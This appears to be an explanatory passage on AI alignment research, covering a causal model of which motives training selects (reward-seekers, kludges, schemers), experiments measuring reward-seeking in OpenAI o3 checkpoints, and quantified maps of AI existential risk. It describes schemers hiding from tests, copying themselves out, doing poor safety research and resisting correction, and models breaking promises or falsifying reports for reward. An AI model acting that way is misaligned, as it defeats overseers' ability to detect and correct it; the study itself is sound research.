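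To estimate how strongly training favours a pattern, one works out which actions the pattern would choose, then follows the arrows to see how much those actions raise its influence. This is often easy if the pattern is a "motivation", meaning that it favours actions it expects to bring about some outcome. For example, a competent paperclip-seeker needs influence to make paperclips, so one can predict that it will find some way to earn reward without predicting its code line by line. Mallen meant this as a way of describing and predicting behaviour, and did not claim that a model contains a separate part for each motive.

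The graph has no loops because the influence comes later than the actions. One reader asked how the graph would apply to a model that keeps learning after deployment. The reply was to pick one point in time and ask which patterns have influence then.

### Different motives with the same score

Suppose a task has ten tests, one of which wrongly requires a bug. If we ignore the reward model, four kinds of motive fare as follows.

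| Motive | Where its aim lies in the graph | Tests passed | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write correct code, as intended | Among the causes of reward, but doesn't cover all of them | 9 | Writes correct code |
| A mixture of narrow motives, such as passing good tests and passing bad ones | Among the causes of reward, and covers all of them | 10 | Depends on the mixture |
| Get reward | At the reward | 10 | Probably acts as if it might still be in training |
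| Make paperclips | After influence in deployment | 10 | Tries to gain long-term power |

Turner's view corresponds to the mixture, which Mallen calls a "kludge". Such a model need not have a single aim. Mallen mentions a model trained by Anthropic researchers that aimed to exploit flaws in its grading when it wrote code but behaved well in ordinary conversation. Some parts of a kludge may be fixed habits or rules that involve no planning.

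Mallen uses the term "fitness-seeker" for an AI that aims at influence in deployment or at something just before it in the graph. Reward-seekers and influence-seekers are both examples. They would behave differently in what Mallen calls an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would take the reward even if it knew that the developers would then train the tendency away, while an influence-seeker would decline in order to stay undetected.

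The paperclip-seeker is a schemer. In CID terms, it has an instrumental control incentive on its reward, because the reward lies on the path from its actions to what it wants. It might also find routes to power that bypass training, such as copying itself out of the company's computers, striking deals with its developers or deliberately doing poor safety research. Trying these could reduce its influence, and it might mistake a trap for a real opportunity and get caught. A schemer may therefore do slightly worse in training than the table indicates.

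The graph shows that if the grading has flaws, the motive the developers intended earns less reward than its rivals, which all three camps could accept. But the graph can't show which rival is more likely, because all of them pass ten tests. Mallen compares training to Bayesian updating, in which evidence adjusts a starting probability. If the starting probabilities of kludges, reward-seeking and scheming are in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, and training favours all three equally, the ratio stays the same.

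The answer then depends on the starting weights, and Mallen lists considerations that pull in different directions:

- *Simplicity* may favour reward-seeking and scheming, because a model may need fewer parameters to store one general motive than many narrow ones.
- *Speed* may favour kludges, since a habit needs little reasoning. It may also favour reward-seekers over schemers, who have to reason about why reward serves their goal.
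- *Numbers* may favour scheming, because a great many different long-term goals would all lead to it.
- *Disuse* may turn schemers into reward-seekers. If a schemer never does anything in training except earn reward, the rest of its goal could wither away.
- *Earlier training* on human text may favour the intended motives.

Mallen does not expect the first dangerous AI systems to have perfectly fit motives. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have earned them more reward, so training could not reinforce those cheats.

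### The number in the log file

A motive can be fit even if its aim has no effect on training. Suppose that the training system writes each episode's reward in a log file, and that nothing reads the file afterwards. Passing more tests raises both the reward used in training and the number in the log:

reward used in training ← test results → number in the log

If a model cares only about the number in the log and can't edit the log, the best it can do is pass tests, so training reinforces it as strongly as it would a reward-seeker. Suppose instead that the model can edit the log. With an hour to spend, it can either pass one more test, which adds 1 to both the logged number and the reward used in training, or type an extra 100 into the log, which adds nothing to that reward. It edits the log, so training no longer favours its motive over the others.

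The two numbers agree only because they have a common cause, like the cook's and the gardener's notes about the bell, so forging one does not change the other. Mallen concludes that training favours motives whose aims correlate with being selected, provided that the correlation still holds when the model tries to achieve the aim. Whether it holds can depend on the model's abilities. This follows from the graph, but would be easy to miss if one looked only at how closely the two numbers had matched in the past.

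Adding an arrow can also change which motives are fittest. Companies usually test a model before they deploy it, and may retrain it or hold it back if they dislike the results. This creates a second path from the model's actions to its influence, which doesn't go through reward. A strict reward-seeker may now lose out because it fails an honest test. Schemers and influence-seekers are less likely to fail, since they want to be deployed. Testing is meant to select for the intended motives, but it might select for competent schemers if the developers can't recognise them.

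The graph also implies a limit to process-based supervision, a safety measure in which people reward a model for the steps it takes instead of the outcomes it achieves. This weakens the link between outcomes and reward, which makes dangerous motives concerned with those outcomes less fit. But Mallen points out that it makes no difference to schemers. They want what follows from being selected, so they will try to meet whatever standard the developers use to select.

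### Objections to the graph

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the model leaves out reflection. He expects powerful AI systems to think about what they want and change their motives in ways that no reward signal selected. Mallen agreed, and wrote in a later clarification that he wished he had made this clearer. He added that reflection "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations!" He compared AI systems to people, whose motives come largely from culture as well as from what helped their ancestors survive. He expects AI systems' motives to keep changing after deployment once the systems can remember more and communicate better.

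Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes one way this could happen. A single copy of a fitness-seeking model might adopt an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or because pursuing reward no longer makes sense in its situation. It could then spread the goal to other copies through shared memory, so the goal would only have to arise once. The original graph would need more variables, for what the copies write and read, to represent this. Mallen called current discussion of such processes quite speculative.

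The order of events in training may also matter. Suppose a model tries a crude cheat early on, gets penalised a few times and never tries anything like it again, so it doesn't discover a subtler version that would have earned more reward. Mallen raised this possibility himself and found it somewhat plausible. If training usually works this way, each update depends heavily on the patterns already present, and a graph of one typical episode won't predict much, so one would have to draw a very long chain of episodes.

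Other researchers have started to study this dependence. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) observed how agents trained on more than 100 sequences of tasks behaved in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns, including "rich-get-richer" effects, in which patterns that start out strong become stronger.

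A commenter rightly objected that the argument from numbers is invalid without an account of which motives neural networks tend to learn. Suppose there are a thousand possible scheming goals and training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing each, but a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing a reward-seeker. Possible schemers then outnumber reward-seekers by a thousand to one, but training is ten times as likely to produce a reward-seeker as a schemer. Mallen had listed the argument as one consideration among several, and referred readers to Joe Carlsmith's work for the sense in which schemers are more numerous. The graph doesn't help resolve the objection because it contains no probabilities for the starting motives.

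Another reader thought that the causal model neglects how companies try to shape motives. Anthropic trains its AIs on documents about themselves and on material they have generated, and OpenAI teaches its AIs a written specification of how to behave. The reader considered such training the most promising approach available, and said it fitted poorly into a framework of starting weights and reward. Mallen partly agreed, but noted that much of this training uses reinforcement learning. He had chosen a causal model because it can describe selection without reward, although the mechanism might be complicated. His reply defends the use of causal models more than this particular graph, which has no variable for a written principle.

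The same reader pointed out that any of the three kinds of motive could lead to good or bad behaviour in deployment. Mallen conceded that this was technically true, but thought schemers far more dangerous than fitness-seekers. He worried even about a schemer with mostly good values, because it would resist correction. The reader suggested that such a model might avoid trying out bad behaviour in training. Mallen replied that this would work only if the good values already controlled everything the model did, and that the model would probably have had to earn reward by cheating for those values to gain that control.

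### A definition that fits any behaviour

Mallen defines a motivation so broadly that, as he observed in a footnote, one can describe any AI system as a collection of motivations, each aimed at producing exactly the action the system takes in a particular context. By this definition, a model that writes a closing bracket after every opening bracket has a motivation to close brackets. He considered the breadth an advantage because it lets one graph cover both planning and rote habits.

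It also means that someone who holds Turner's view never has to give it up, because they can attribute anything a model does to a kludge. If a model starts to cheat in a new kind of task, a believer in reward-seeking can say that it wants reward, and a believer in habits can add one more habit to the list, which would relabel the behaviour without explaining it. A diagram with an arrow between every pair of variables has the same weakness, since it can fit any data.

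The categories are meaningful if people commit in advance to what a model will do when its circumstances change. If a model comes to believe that its grader has different preferences, it should behave as before if it has only habits and no idea of reward, but change its behaviour if it seeks reward. Mallen wrote in his clarification that observers often see models cheat without asking which motive was responsible, even though a coherent desire for reward would be much more worrying in a stronger model than a handful of tricks tuned to its training tasks.

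### A race between reward-seeking and local skill

Mallen argued that very narrow kludges do badly when training is varied. Each time a model meets a new environment, it lacks a suitable habit, so training strengthens any general motive that already leads to the right actions. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, one motive for each might be enough for the model to do well. The amount of variety in training is therefore a possible crux between people who expect kludges and people who expect reward-seeking.

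*Physics of RL* (2026) turns this idea into a mathematical toy model and names the behavioral selection model as its starting point. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it relies on skills specific to the task. If p is the proportion of reward-seeking attempts, then

expected reward = p × (average reward when reward-seeking) + (1 − p) × (average reward otherwise)

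Suppose a model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts, and these earn 0.8 on average while the rest earn 0.5. The expected reward is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.503. Training makes the higher-reward kind of attempt more common, so reward-seeking begins to spread. But the model also gets better at each approach with practice, and at first 99% of its practice goes to the local skills it uses in the other attempts. If those skills come to earn as much as reward-seeking before reward-seeking is common, it stops spreading. Reward-seeking can become common first if its initial advantage is large enough or if the model gets better at it quickly.

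The result changes when there are many environments and reward-seeking carries over from one to another. Thinking about the grader in one task then makes the model more likely to think about it in others, while a trick for passing one task's tests is of little use elsewhere. In simulations with up to 10,000 environments, reward-seeking became dominant once training included enough of them. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments were needed, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

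These results depend on assumptions that the post describes as unrealistic. It assumes that each attempt either is reward-seeking or isn't, that both approaches can eventually earn a perfect score, and that skills learned through ordinary practice on a task don't help a model that is reasoning about reward. Relaxing the last assumption could make reward-seeking even more likely to win, because a reward-seeker could use those skills too. A commenter also noted that arithmetic transfers well between tasks without being reward-seeking, so transfer alone can't define the difference between the two approaches.

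Another commenter asked whether the author meant to separate good outcomes from bad ones. The author said no, and added that a reward-seeker could behave perfectly well. The commenter then objected that the post blurred two distinctions: whether an agent plans ahead, and whether it treats the reward process as part of the world it can change. A planner that takes its reward function as fixed, and so never tries to alter it, could still be dangerous. If the function counts steps, for example, the planner could force its user to exercise all day.

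*Physics of RL* proposes tests on small language models in which researchers can set or measure each quantity, such as how well reward-seeking transfers, and says that analysing existing training runs would be hopelessly complicated. One commenter said the idea that motives differ in how fast they can be learned was probably an improvement on the behavioral selection model, and added that they would previously have explained the matter differently. This modest change of view came from the equations, since Mallen's graph has no variable for speed of learning.

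### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. Watching a model isn't enough to measure reward-seeking, because a model that serves its users and one that serves the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the users want. The researchers therefore intervene to set the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.

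They did this by further training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader liked might have failed, because the model could disbelieve the claim or recognise that it was being tested. The documents described what someone preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model could not just imitate an example.

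The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. Their first design changed the model's beliefs about one authority at a time, and it didn't work. When documents said that European Union law favoured a certain coding style, the model inferred that the leadership agreed and adopted the style. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents mentioned.

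The final design puts two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

(rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

A positive result means the model favours the grader. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. To check the method, the researchers trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority. On short programming tasks, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. One exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers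 attributed this to that version's weak training and noted that the original model already favoured the grader.

They then examined four saved copies, or checkpoints, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and EU law, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed in the other two.

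A further experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
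|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Most of the late checkpoint's honesty in this task depended on what it believed about the grader. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports. Models that had learned to cheat on tests were also more sensitive to the grader. In short programming tasks, the average difference in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

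The late o3 checkpoint behaved in ways that a model with only habits and no concept of reward would not. The experiment is good evidence against the strongest form of the habit view, in which trained models never act on beliefs about reward. Højmark and colleagues cite and accept Turner's point that a model can earn high reward without such beliefs, and the experiment doesn't refute it. They treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that may vary between contexts, so a model could seek reward when it writes code and act on other motives in conversation. Mallen would call this mix of motives a kludge, with reward-seeking as one of its parts.

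The measure also cannot distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer. A model that pursues reward for its own sake and one that pursues it to protect another goal would both follow the grader, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. Mallen's honest tests could help separate them, because a schemer has a reason to turn down a reward that would lead developers to retrain it.

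*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Based on the toy model, Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce reward-seeking. The comparison can't show this, because Olmo differs from the model in the original study in many other ways. It does show that reinforcement learning doesn't make every model noticeably more reward-seeking.

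### Measuring how traits spread

Other work tries to measure the selection that Mallen's arrows describe. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, consider any trait that one can score in a model's outputs, such as flattery. A training step makes some outputs more likely and others less so. If ω is the factor by which an output's probability changes and s is its score for the trait, the average level of the trait changes by

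Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

The first term is the covariance of ω and s, which is positive if training tends to make outputs that show the trait more likely. The second term measures changes in the scores themselves. It is zero for traits that can be judged from the output alone, such as flattery, because the same answer gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. This formula is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

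Suppose that half of a model's answers are flattering and score 1 for flattery, while the rest score 0. A training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.8. The covariance between the score and the multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.5, or 0.1, and the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 60%. This could happen even if the reward didn't depend on flattery, because flattering answers could simply be correct more often. Flattery would then be like the number in the log file, which went up because it shared a cause with reward.

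Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions. Each question came with a user's hint, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the experiment. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The formula closely tracked changes in how readily the model followed wrong hints. Because the formula is a mathematical identity, the experiments tested whether researchers can estimate its terms well from samples. The formula shows how much a trait is spreading during training, but it doesn't explain why the trait is correlated with reward.

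Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers, led by Teun van der Weij, come from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and include Shlegeris. Their aim of quantifying these pressures is similar to that of *Physics of RL*, which van der Weij commented on in draft. They tested the framework on several training set-ups, and hope that measurements will "offer common ground for comparing and testing the qualitative arguments" in this debate.

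### The graph's part in the tests

Of these works, only *Physics of RL* clearly grew out of the behavioral selection model. Shlegeris is a personal link between the graph and Apollo Research's framework. Højmark and colleagues cite Mallen and Shlegeris, along with earlier writers, when they define a reward-seeker. But their experiment doesn't depend on the graph, and they cite older work for their expectation that reinforcement learning encourages reward-seeking. The equation that Soubki and colleagues use follows from the definition of an average.

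One comment on Mallen's post anticipated the o3 experiment. The commenter wanted someone to test whether models would go along with rewards for arbitrary or bad behaviour, and guessed that a late checkpoint from Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI would do whatever was rewarded much more than other models would. The late o3 checkpoint came from that same work, and it proved far more sensitive to the grader than the early one. The commenter had used the post to make a prediction that could have failed, though the comment may not have inspired the study.

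The graph has also influenced the vocabulary people use. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the graph's categories to argue that the reasons for expecting reward-seekers apply equally to other fitness-seekers. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, adopts the graph's central term and argues that better language could lead to better alignment science. Shared vocabulary makes predictions easier to compare, but people can adopt it without changing their predictions.

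Turner is not known to have changed his view, and the graph gave him little reason to, since it lists kludges among the fittest outcomes. Mallen made the clearest concessions, accepting that reflection might matter more than anything in his graph. Part of the dispute is now about quantities that researchers can measure, including how varied training is, how well reward-seeking transfers between tasks and how often a model reasons about reward at the start. The disagreement about schemers has changed less, because it depends on goals that might never become visible in training.

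## Maps of the whole disagreement about AI risk

The arguments about shutdown and reward-seeking belong to a larger disagreement over how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah mapped in a single diagram the hypotheses they considered most important to that disagreement, hoping to help researchers find where their views differed. Later projects tried to turn the map into a calculation, and then to have language models draw such maps from written arguments.

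### The map of 2019

Many of the map's boxes contain a question, such as whether the first AGI will act like a single agent with goals, or whether AI abilities will jump suddenly. Others contain arguments, possible catastrophes or approaches to research. An arrow means that a view about one box gives some reason to favour or reject another. Cottier and Shah warned that these relations were loose, not logical implications. The boxes have no probabilities, so the map is not a Bayesian network and nobody can calculate a risk from it.

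Suppose one researcher expects a sudden jump in AI abilities and thinks the warning signs of a catastrophe would be nearly impossible to recognise. On the map, these views favour research that aims for something close to a proof that a system is safe. Another researcher expects slow progress and thinks a system that tries to help its overseers will tend to correct small errors in its own goals. These views favour fixing problems as they appear. The map shows both researchers that their choice of research depends on how sudden and how visible they expect failures to be, but it gives neither a reason to change their views.

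Eight researchers commented on drafts, including Eric Drexler, whose model of many limited AI services is one of the positions on the map. Readers of the published version mostly suggested improvements. One asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to people being outcompeted economically. A few months later, one of the map's makers replied that they weren't certain of the original reason but tried to reconstruct it. Another reader noted that the map left out non-technical questions, such as whether AI developers will be careful without outside pressure, and the mapmaker agreed that this was a crux.

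In 2021 a third reader began rebuilding the map in Bayesian network software to add numbers. The reader found some obvious arrows missing, including one from the success of current machine learning methods to a world with many powerful AIs, and asked whether the map was still relevant to anyone's plans. The discussion contains no example of two people using the map to work through a disagreement.

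### MTAIR and the missing probabilities

*Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) introduced a much larger model based on this map. Manheim's team built it in Analytica, a program for quantitative decision models. A node is either a variable, such as the rate of hardware progress, or a module that opens into its own diagram. An arrow means that information about the first node affects the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes it. The arrows never form a loop, so the model would become a Bayesian network if someone supplied all the probabilities.

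The team hoped to use the finished model to compare strategies for making AI safe, a comparison that requires causal arrows. The team noted that some of the model's arrows were causal, but a user would have to know which ones.

In the model, dangerous misalignment occurs only if high-level machine intelligence arrives, nobody has aligned it beforehand, and people fail to correct it as they go. Faster progress makes correction harder. It also tends to widen the leading project's advantage over its rivals, which makes it easier for that project to overpower everyone else.

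One module estimates whether a project could take over simply by outgrowing the world economy. As an invented example, suppose a project starts with 1% of the world's output and doubles every six months while everyone else stands still. It would need between six and seven doublings, or about 3.3 years, to match the rest of the world. If its nearest rival is only two years behind, it cannot take over in this way. Two people who disagree about takeover could then argue about the growth rate and the length of the lead. The team treated matching the rest of the world's output as an upper limit on the advantage a project would need, because dictators have taken over countries through manipulation while holding far less than half the wealth.

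The next step was to ask experts for probabilities. A computer would then draw a value for every variable thousands of times and count how often a catastrophe followed. Users could replace the experts' numbers with their own. But experts who use a term differently are answering different questions, so the team first designed a card-sorting exercise. Each expert would group cards bearing terms from AI safety and explain the grouping, and the team would compare the results. The team said it aimed to understand the debates, not settle them.

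By 2021 the team had tried the exercise on its own members but not on outside experts. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), still describes an initial version of software that "can incorporate probability estimates". No results from outside experts appear to have followed, so the planned elicitation probably never took place. The team did consult experts about the model's structure, and it listed faults in the model. For example, the part on catastrophes could not represent a world where some advanced systems are aligned and others are not.

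### Six premises and a product

The best-known attempt to quantify the whole argument is much simpler. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their strategic situation.

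| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product | Running product with both 40% estimates doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% | 42% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% | 27% |
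| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 22% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 21% |

Someone who agrees with Carlsmith on four premises but gives 80% to each of the other two will therefore put the risk at 21% instead of 5%. The two of them now know to discuss how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could stop a dangerous one. They can ignore the last premise, because certainty about it would only raise Carlsmith's figure from 5.1% to 5.4%. Halving any premise's probability would halve the result, but a probability that is already high has little room to rise.

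Multiplying the estimates doesn't show whether 40% or 80% is right. It also assumes very little, because each estimate takes all the earlier premises into account. A diagram of the argument would have an arrow from every premise to every later one, so it wouldn't rule out any dependence between them. A critic can only dispute the numbers or point to catastrophes that happen some other way. Several reviewers later put their own numbers on Carlsmith's premises, and their overall estimates ranged from well under 1% to well over 50%.

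### Whether long chains understate risk

A common objection to such calculations is that people can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a 2015 forecast in which Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump an even chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

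When people estimate the probability of a later premise, they may not fully account for the earlier ones being true. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Carlsmith's third and fifth premises are each 70% likely if it is fast and 10% likely if it is slow, so each is 40% likely on its own. But if the third premise is true, progress was probably fast, and the probability of the fifth rises to 62.5%. Someone who forgets this and uses 40% will report a total risk of 5.1% instead of 8.0%. The speed of progress is a confounder, and a diagram that includes it, as MTAIR's does, makes the mistake easier to notice.

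People also avoid extreme probabilities, so dividing an argument into more steps can lower the total, though it should not. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides a closely related argument differently, with a separate claim that some AI systems will be able to distinguish training from deployment. If someone splits one of Carlsmith's 40% premises into two and gives each part a 50% probability, the premise falls to 25% and the total risk to 3.2%, without any new evidence about AI.

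A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two to his estimate for scenarios that do not fit the premises. Nate Soares, who thinks catastrophe is much more likely, has argued that it could happen in many separate ways.

Defenders of the method can reply that the multiplication is exact if each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. The objection is then to how people choose the numbers, which they can also do badly without a list of premises. The same bias can also make an author overstate the risk, and tends to do so when the author treats safety as the outcome that needs many steps. For example, if safety requires six precautions to succeed, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones succeed, the chance that all six succeed is only 26%. A reader can calculate the probabilities of catastrophe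 and safety separately, and look for the reason if they don't add up to 100%.

In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith reported that his own estimate had risen to more than 10%. The new total alone doesn't show which premise he reconsidered. Doubling either of the 40% estimates would give about 10%, and so would smaller increases in several estimates or more weight on scenarios outside the list.

### Networks drawn by a language model

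Building such models by hand takes a long time, which was one reason for the AMTAIR project. In the master's thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) uses a language model to turn a written argument into a Bayesian network. Each node is a claim that can be true or false, and each arrow stands for a causal influence asserted in the text. The language model first lists the claims and the influences between them. It then gives each claim a probability for every combination of truth values of the claims that influence it, using numbers in the text or translating words such as "likely" into numbers.

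Meyer applied the method to Carlsmith's report. The MTAIR team had already done something similar by hand. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the thesis, the team's software demonstration used Carlsmith's argument as an "inside view" and combined it with estimates based on more general considerations.

To see what a good extraction would look like, Meyer had Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer independently convert another paper on AI risk into a network by hand. They agreed almost perfectly on the main claims and arrows, but their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. For example, the paper says that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", which Meyer thought a reasonable reader could take to mean anything from 40% to 70%. Each person took four to six hours, while the program took less than two minutes.

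Small differences in how readers interpret a word like "likely" compound over the steps of an argument. If an argument has six steps, each described as "likely", a reader who takes the word to mean 70% gets a 12% probability that all six hold, while one who takes it to mean 80% gets 26%. These readers could seem to disagree about AI when they only interpret the word differently.

The comparison's results on structure are encouraging, but it involved only one paper and two readers. Meyer left full validation to future work, and some of the results in the thesis are predictions of what a proper test would find. A sample policy analysis estimates that compulsory safety certificates would cut the risk in Carlsmith's model from about 5% to 1.2%, by reducing the probability that someone deploys a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%. But the 70% is not one of the six numbers that Carlsmith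 multiplied, and Meyer assumed the effect of the certificates.

Meyer expected that networks built from different experts' views would reveal hidden agreement and show which differences matter, but the thesis did not test this on people who disagreed. Some disagreements may be hard to capture in a network. *Why They Disagree*, a study of opinions about AI risk on a popular podcast, sorts the premises of optimists and pessimists into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A Bayesian network can represent factual and causal premises directly, but two people who define a term differently need separate nodes for it.

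### Putting the two sides together

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to look for cruxes, though without a map. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

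This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's, which also covers a future where people survive but permanently lose power to AI. One worried participant lowered their forecast partly because they had come to think that kind of takeover was more likely than extinction or collapse. The two projects' forecasts are therefore not directly comparable.

Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. They debated on a private forum and in paired video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. The organisers turned 33 into quick forecasts and chose four for longer study. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. In effect, they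 filled in a two-node Bayesian network, crux → catastrophe.

| | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small movement had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately.

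The organisers also calculated how much resolving each crux could be expected to narrow the gap. One of the best cruxes was whether, before 2030, METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

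As an example of a much better crux, suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 25%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both are waiting for the result of a test for some dangerous ability.

| | Chance that the test finds the ability | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

The gap is now 24 points. It would be 24.5 points if the test found the ability and 4.5 if it didn't, so an observer who thought both results equally likely would expect it to shrink to 14.5. The expected gap can shrink only because the two forecasters disagree about how likely each result is. If they agreed, each person's forecast after the test would on average equal their forecast now, so the expected gap could not shrink.

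An earlier tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI in the short term while disagreeing about extinction. If the same was true of these 22 people, it would help explain why the questions about 2030 did so little to bring their views closer. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that if one question could be expected to remove much of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

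The groups also had different cruxes. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Evidence that would change one group's views would often leave the other's unchanged. One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

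The worried group and the sceptics agreed about more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, so the arrival of powerful AI was not their main dispute. They also gave similar probabilities to AI causing some very bad outcome within a thousand years, including a great loss of life or well-being short of extinction. The worried group put this at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. But the worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

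The study therefore moved part of the dispute from whether AI is dangerous to how fast the danger will arrive and how well society will respond. It also found that the worried group was more willing than the sceptics to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting, and said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. A more detailed map might widen this disagreement, because adding boxes and arrows to an argument gives the sceptics more steps to distrust.

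Readers noted that the lack of movement was partly due to how the study chose its participants. The organisers had picked the sceptics for their low forecasts, and the sceptics had already taken part in the earlier tournament without being persuaded. One commenter thought the result was still informative, since longer debate could have exposed gaps in the sceptics' reasoning and raised their forecasts by a few points. Controlled experiments on groups that use Bayesian networks avoid this selection problem, but they use puzzles with known answers.

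Most of the questions about 2030 are still open, but one forecast from the earlier tournament can already be checked. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so both groups predicted too late a date, though the experts were closer. Rosenberg and colleagues left open how much accurate short-term forecasts should count in favour of anyone's forecast for 2100.

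## Why small babies of smokers seemed to survive better

Most forecasts in the dispute about AI risk will take years to check, but epidemiologists, who study patterns of disease in populations, can compare a causal graph with millions of existing records. One of their best-known graphs concerns a puzzle about newborn babies.

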